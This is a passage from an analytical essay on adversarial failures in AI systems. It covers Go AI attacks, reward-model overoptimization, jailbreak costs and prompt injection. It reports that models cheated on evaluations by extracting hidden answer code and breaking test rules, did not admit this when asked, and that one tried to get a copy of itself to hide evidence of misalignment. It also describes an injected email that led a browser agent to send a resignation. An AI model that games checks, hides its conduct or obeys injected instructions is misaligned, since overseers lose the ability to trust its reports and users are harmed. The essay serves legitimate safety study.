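Go avoids the problem of invalid labels, because the rules always determine who won. It also seems like an easy place to remove failing inputs, because the best programs play far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and people can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack that beat KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

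KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers beat the December 2023 network. One of them won without a ring, by exploiting the network's tendency to give away two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training games, but another ring attacker then beat the May 2024 network.

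For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. It did much worse against the last attacker in the series and against a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines small local patterns, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new program played at the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it before,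 won 2.5% of their games.

| Defended program | Attacker | Program's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Attack without a ring | 512 visits | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
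| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so all the KataGo results in the table are against very strong play. Training the attackers also took less computation than training the programs they beat: 6% as much for the attack without a ring, 26% for the last attacker in the series, and less than 5% for the fresh attacker.

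The defences helped. The original attacker won 97% of its games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the fresh attacker won only 4% against the program with nine rounds of training. But this program still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker in the series, even with 16 times as much search. Someone who tested it against only the fresh attacker might have concluded that training had nearly removed the weakness.

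The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can handle all the rings about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the rings in its training data without learning a general rule about rings. This closely resembles the earlier problem of rules that agree on the training data, except that here even thousands of examples of the exception weren't enough to teach the general rule.

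Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the weakness can be fixed. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks was harder. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training to speed up the search. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots. Training against a varied population of opponents could fix that.

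### Larger language models

The most systematic study of size and robustness in language models is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), from FAR AI, which also ran the Go experiments. The researchers used two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, so that a wrong answer was easy to recognise. The attacks added a short piece of text to each input. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the text was added and incorrectly afterwards.

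Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller. Size made no apparent difference when models had to decide whether the first word in a prompt was longer than the second.

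A few lines of code can compute the exact answer to the word-length task. The largest models in that family classified at least 96% of ordinary examples correctly, so they had learned something close to the rule. Attacks still caused errors on some inputs, so the models hadn't learned the rule itself. The base objective here is far simpler than human values and certainly fits in billions of parameters, so limited capacity can't explain these failures.

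Adversarial training worked much better than size alone. Howe and colleagues trained each model in rounds, mixing attacked inputs with ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

This protection weakened as attacks differed more from the one used in training. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. When the added text came slightly before the end of the input instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost more of it. When the text came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues tested this case with only one training run per model.

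Howe and colleagues also found that, for a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, using 100 times as much computation for training would raise the attacker's only tenfold. But larger models took more computation to attack to begin with. The researchers think that if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation than defending them.

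That would be good news for defenders, but the prediction is about how much computation an attack needs, not whether failing inputs remain. In these experiments, the success rate rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, even against adversarially trained models. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and most were classifiers rather than assistants. In one test with safety-trained chat models, larger models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this mainly to larger models learning more from the safety training.

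Larger models also do better on odd inputs that did not come from a search for failures. *FLUKE* (2025) made small changes to mathematics problems and scored three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on how much each kind of change harmed their results. A lower score means less harm.

| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
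| Active or passive voice | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |

Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and in three of the four rows the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one. Negation stayed difficult at every size, perhaps because it changes a sentence's meaning rather than its appearance.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern when it divided the same text into tokens in unusual ways. On mathematics problems in several languages, this reduced performance by 21.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16.2% for one with 14 billion. The two models performed about equally well on normally divided text, so the larger model wasn't just better at mathematics. Across all benchmarks, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters helped much more than going from 8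 to 14 billion.

These two studies are encouraging for ordinary use, where misspelt or oddly formatted text is common. They provide little evidence about adversarial inputs, because random changes can be harmless even where a search would find a failure, as in the earlier experiment with handwritten digits.

### Defences that fail when the attack changes

A defence can look successful only because its testers used the wrong attack. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and designs the attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences for language models with stronger adaptive attacks, which got past them. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in material that a model reads.

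Image classifiers have a similar history. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests found flaws in most of the defences proposed over a decade. Often the attack that exposed the flaw already existed when the defence was published. RobustBench still lists several of these failures, including a defence from a leading 2019 conference with a robust accuracy of 0.28%.

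The authors define adversarial alignment as a model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone alters its input. They argue that researchers studying language models risk repeating the earlier mistakes, because this ability is much harder to measure in a chat model than in an image classifier.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. An image label is right or wrong, but people disagree about which replies are harmful. A reply can also fall between a refusal and a harmful answer, as when the model agrees to help but gives useless instructions. Researchers often let another language model judge the replies, but Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which such judges did little better than guessing. The same replies may also get a different score after a company updates the judge.

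Some benchmark scores depend both on a model's robustness and on choices about how it should behave. For example, a benchmark might count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. If the developers never trained the model to avoid this, it may reproduce such text even without an attack. Its low score then reflects a difference between its training objective and the benchmark's, rather than a failure to meet its own.

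Researchers testing language models also lack a useful check that they have for image classifiers. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit can always succeed by replacing it with a picture of something else, so a test in which a classifier resists this attacker must be faulty. For language models, Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated attacks could fail even without any limit on the input, while skilled people still succeeded. A low success rate for an automated attack may therefore show only that the attack is weak.

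They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download, with shared rankings like those for image classifiers. This would make it easier to tell whether robustness is improving, but a defence that does well on a narrow, measurable task may not work on the broader one that people care about. Howe and colleagues made the same trade-off when they chose spam classification over open conversation.

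### Harder to find, or absent

Attacks and certificates together give a range for a network's true robustness. For one small network on RobustBench, this range is very narrow: attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, and a certificate guarantees 32.24%. This means 32.24% of the test images are known to have no failing inputs in their neighbourhoods, 67.36% are known to have them, and only 0.4% are in doubt. However, the network correctly classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images.

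The record-holding network is far more accurate, but its robustness is much less certain. Failing inputs are known for 26.29% of the test images. For the other 73.71%, the standard attacks found none, either because none exist or because the attacks weren't good enough. The network's developers have made failures harder to find around many photographs, but they haven't shown that the failures are gone.

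For images, the point would be settled for changes within the usual limit if someone proved that a network with an ordinary accuracy of around 95% labels nearly all valid test images correctly under every such change. The proof would have to use labels that people still accept after the change. Otherwise it would require wrong answers on images like the horse that turned into a deer.

Nobody can check every possible game of Go, so a convincing test of a defended program would have to use attackers. Several teams could train new attackers against the program, using different methods and at least as much computation as the program's own training. If the attackers' win rates stayed near zero at every level of search, even when the teams used ten or a hundred times as much computation, the weakness would probably be gone. A single new ring attack with a high win rate would show that the weakness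 remained.

The same kind of test could work for language models. If failing inputs remain but are hard to find, the success rate should keep rising as attackers use more computation, as it did for Howe and colleagues. If training has removed them, the rate should level off at zero, even for attacks unlike those used in training. However, the test can only detect failing inputs that a search can reach. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would also give a success rate of zero, however much computation the attackers used.

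## Are the failing inputs reached in use?

A failing input does no harm until a system receives it. That can happen by chance, through a person who searches for the input and sends it, or through the system's own optimization. Chance matters most when failing inputs are common. A person will search for one if the likely gain is worth the effort. The system's own optimization mainly finds errors that raise a score. The system may choose a bad plan if a grader overrates it, whereas underrating a good plan only causes a missed opportunity.

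Some failures turn up by chance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions natural images that are hard for a wide variety of models. Rarer failures also turn up if people use a system often enough, but the average failure rate is a poor guide to what search and optimization will find.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to systematically measure what happens when a system optimizes against an imperfect grader. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of replies. Then they optimized a language model's replies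 against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy's favourite wins. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the replies from the model's ordinary behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n selection it is

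KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. With n = 1, there is no selection and the KL is 0. With n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 0.999 ≈ 5.91. If d is the square root of the KL, the change in the gold score follows the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at d = α/β. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

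| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 1 trillion | 26.63 | 5.16 | −0.17 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The last two rows extend the curve far beyond anything they measured.

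Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, halving β would move the peak from about 1,400 replies to about 200 billion and double the gain at the peak. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the replies barely changed where the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy's score. If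 Gao and colleagues are right, selection was reaching the proxy's failing inputs without any attacker.

Developers can stop optimizing before the peak or limit the KL, which in these experiments had much the same effect as stopping early. But Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. Suppose training changes a model's replies to one prompt in a million, and the model now always answers that prompt with a harmful reply it used to give one time in a million. The KL for that prompt is log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, but the average over all prompts is about 0.000014.

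Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback during reinforcement learning should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it k times raises the final gold score by βd log k, where β is the constant for reinforcement learning. They assume, but did not test, that the constants stay the same in every round.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. In their simplified model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain is at most

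σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on the KL and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise this maximum. More data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), as the theory predicts. That formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels always matched the gold scores, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

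The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. If a proxy gave the correct expected reward, given its data, no amount of optimization against it would make the average result worse. The losses that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that misestimate the expected reward from their data, and the theorem doesn't cover those errors.

The experiments confirm with newer and larger models that the amount of preference data limits what optimization can achieve. However, no people supplied labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies without training the model that wrote them. They cite methods that reduce overoptimization by combining several reward models or by giving cautious scores. They also cite a 2026 theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent that optimizes over a large space of outcomes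 very probably does catastrophically badly.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

### Systems that exploit errors in scoring

By 2026, more capable systems were finding scoring errors on their own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

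METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The results depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
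|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. On several of the most informative long tasks, every attempt it recorded involved cheating, so excluding those attempts left no data. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, although it believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

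The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In the tests of hacking skills, three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems while following clear rules. All five tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

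The failing inputs in these tests are pieces of work that the scoring program accepts even though they don't solve the task. The models produced them without anyone leading them to do so. This behaviour looks more like pursuit of a different objective than a mistake, because the models were competently working towards a passing score. The behaviour did little harm in a test, but a company that used the same program to train a model would be rewarding the model for cheating.

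### What it costs to break safeguards

Finding failing inputs for the best-defended systems now takes much more work. AISI's experts attack AI systems with the developers' cooperation, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart, in which the experts sought answers that could help someone misuse biology. The first system took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

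AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts needed about 5 hours to jailbreak systems for biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas, and only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Systems whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

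For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated how much money an attacker using FAR AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
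|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

FAR AI says that its result does not certify that the two strongest models are safe, since it tried only a selection of attacks. It also assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An attacker can choose the most weakly defended model that is capable enough, so strong defences on one model protect the public only if other capable models have them too.

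Higher costs still deter some attackers. FAR AI had earlier compared AI systems with ordinary software, where most major operating systems almost certainly contain serious flaws that most attackers can't find. A cost of $14,000 would deter someone who was merely curious, but not a government or a wealthy criminal group. An attacker can also reuse a jailbreak until the developer notices and blocks it, and over 1,000 uses, $14,000 comes to $14 per use.

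### Hostile instructions in content

A failing input can reach a system even when its user isn't attacking it. In prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile instructions in an email or web page that the system reads while doing an ordinary task for the user, so an input that would almost never arise by chance can arrive during normal use.

Officials and developers have openly acknowledged that prompt injection is hard to prevent. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it may never be completely eliminated. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone enters database commands where a website expects data such as a name. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts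 the next token from all the text it receives.

David C therefore recommends reducing both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it can do. For example, when a system reads material from a stranger, it should have no more power to act than that stranger has. Ordinary code can enforce this limit whatever the model outputs. If the remaining risk is too high for a task, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

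Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained another model to attack this agent. In one demonstration, the attacking model wrote an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

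OpenAI trains the agent against attacks like this one and aims to find them before outsiders do. Its attacking model has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to the public. OpenAI says this approach can make attacks harder to carry out, but that the nature of the problem makes guarantees difficult.

These statements come from one company and one agency's technical expert, and neither is a proof. David C's argument is about current language models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. Both sources expect some attacks to succeed until that happens.

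### What would change each side's mind

The reward-model experiments support Turner's claim that a system pursuing a grader's scores will seek out the grader's errors. They can't test his claim that an agent that values the task itself will avoid those errors, because best-of-n selection uses only the score.

The cheating results come closer to a test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had mainly valued solving its tasks, it would have had little reason to extract the expected answer. Turner could reply that its training failed to give it that value. That reply would fit his view that instilling the right values is moderately hard to hard, but his reassurance would then not yet apply to some of the most capable systems in use.

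It would count against Turner's claim if an agent clearly valued its task in other ways, for instance by reporting its own mistakes when this lowered its score, but still looked for errors in scoring. The evidence would be stronger if such agents did this more often as they became more capable. Turner's critics should reconsider if more capable systems almost stopped cheating. To test this, researchers could plant an easy exploit in a task, make sure the system had noticed it, and give no sign that anyone was watching.

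A low rate of detected cheating would not be enough to show that a model rarely cheats. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that ordinary pre-release testing can't settle whether a model has improved or is hiding its behaviour, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

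Prompt injection limits how far an agent can protect itself by avoiding danger. An agent whose job is to read email can't avoid email the way Turner's man can avoid the vacation home. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow instructions. This is the same kind of avoidance, but people have to do it for the agent. Turner had already accepted that an attacker who controls what an agent sees could fool it, so successful injections don't refute him, but they do mean that good values alone won't keep an email-reading agent away from inputs it fails on.

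On the worst-case view, a single failure may cause a catastrophe. People and AI systems do reach failing inputs, but none of the failures described here was catastrophic. The resignation letter was a demonstration, and the cheating happened in tests. The jailbreaks for biological misuse are the closest to a serious danger, although AISI cautions that it measured whether models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

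Someone who holds the worst-case view would have reason to worry less if well-funded attackers with full access to powerful systems tried for years and never did more than small, reversible damage. A long period without a known disaster would be weaker evidence, because a system might still fail on an input that nobody can produce yet. Those who accept a small failure rate should reconsider if one failing input caused irreversible harm despite limits on what the system could do, or if AI systems gained more power to act while their safeguards stopped getting harder to break.
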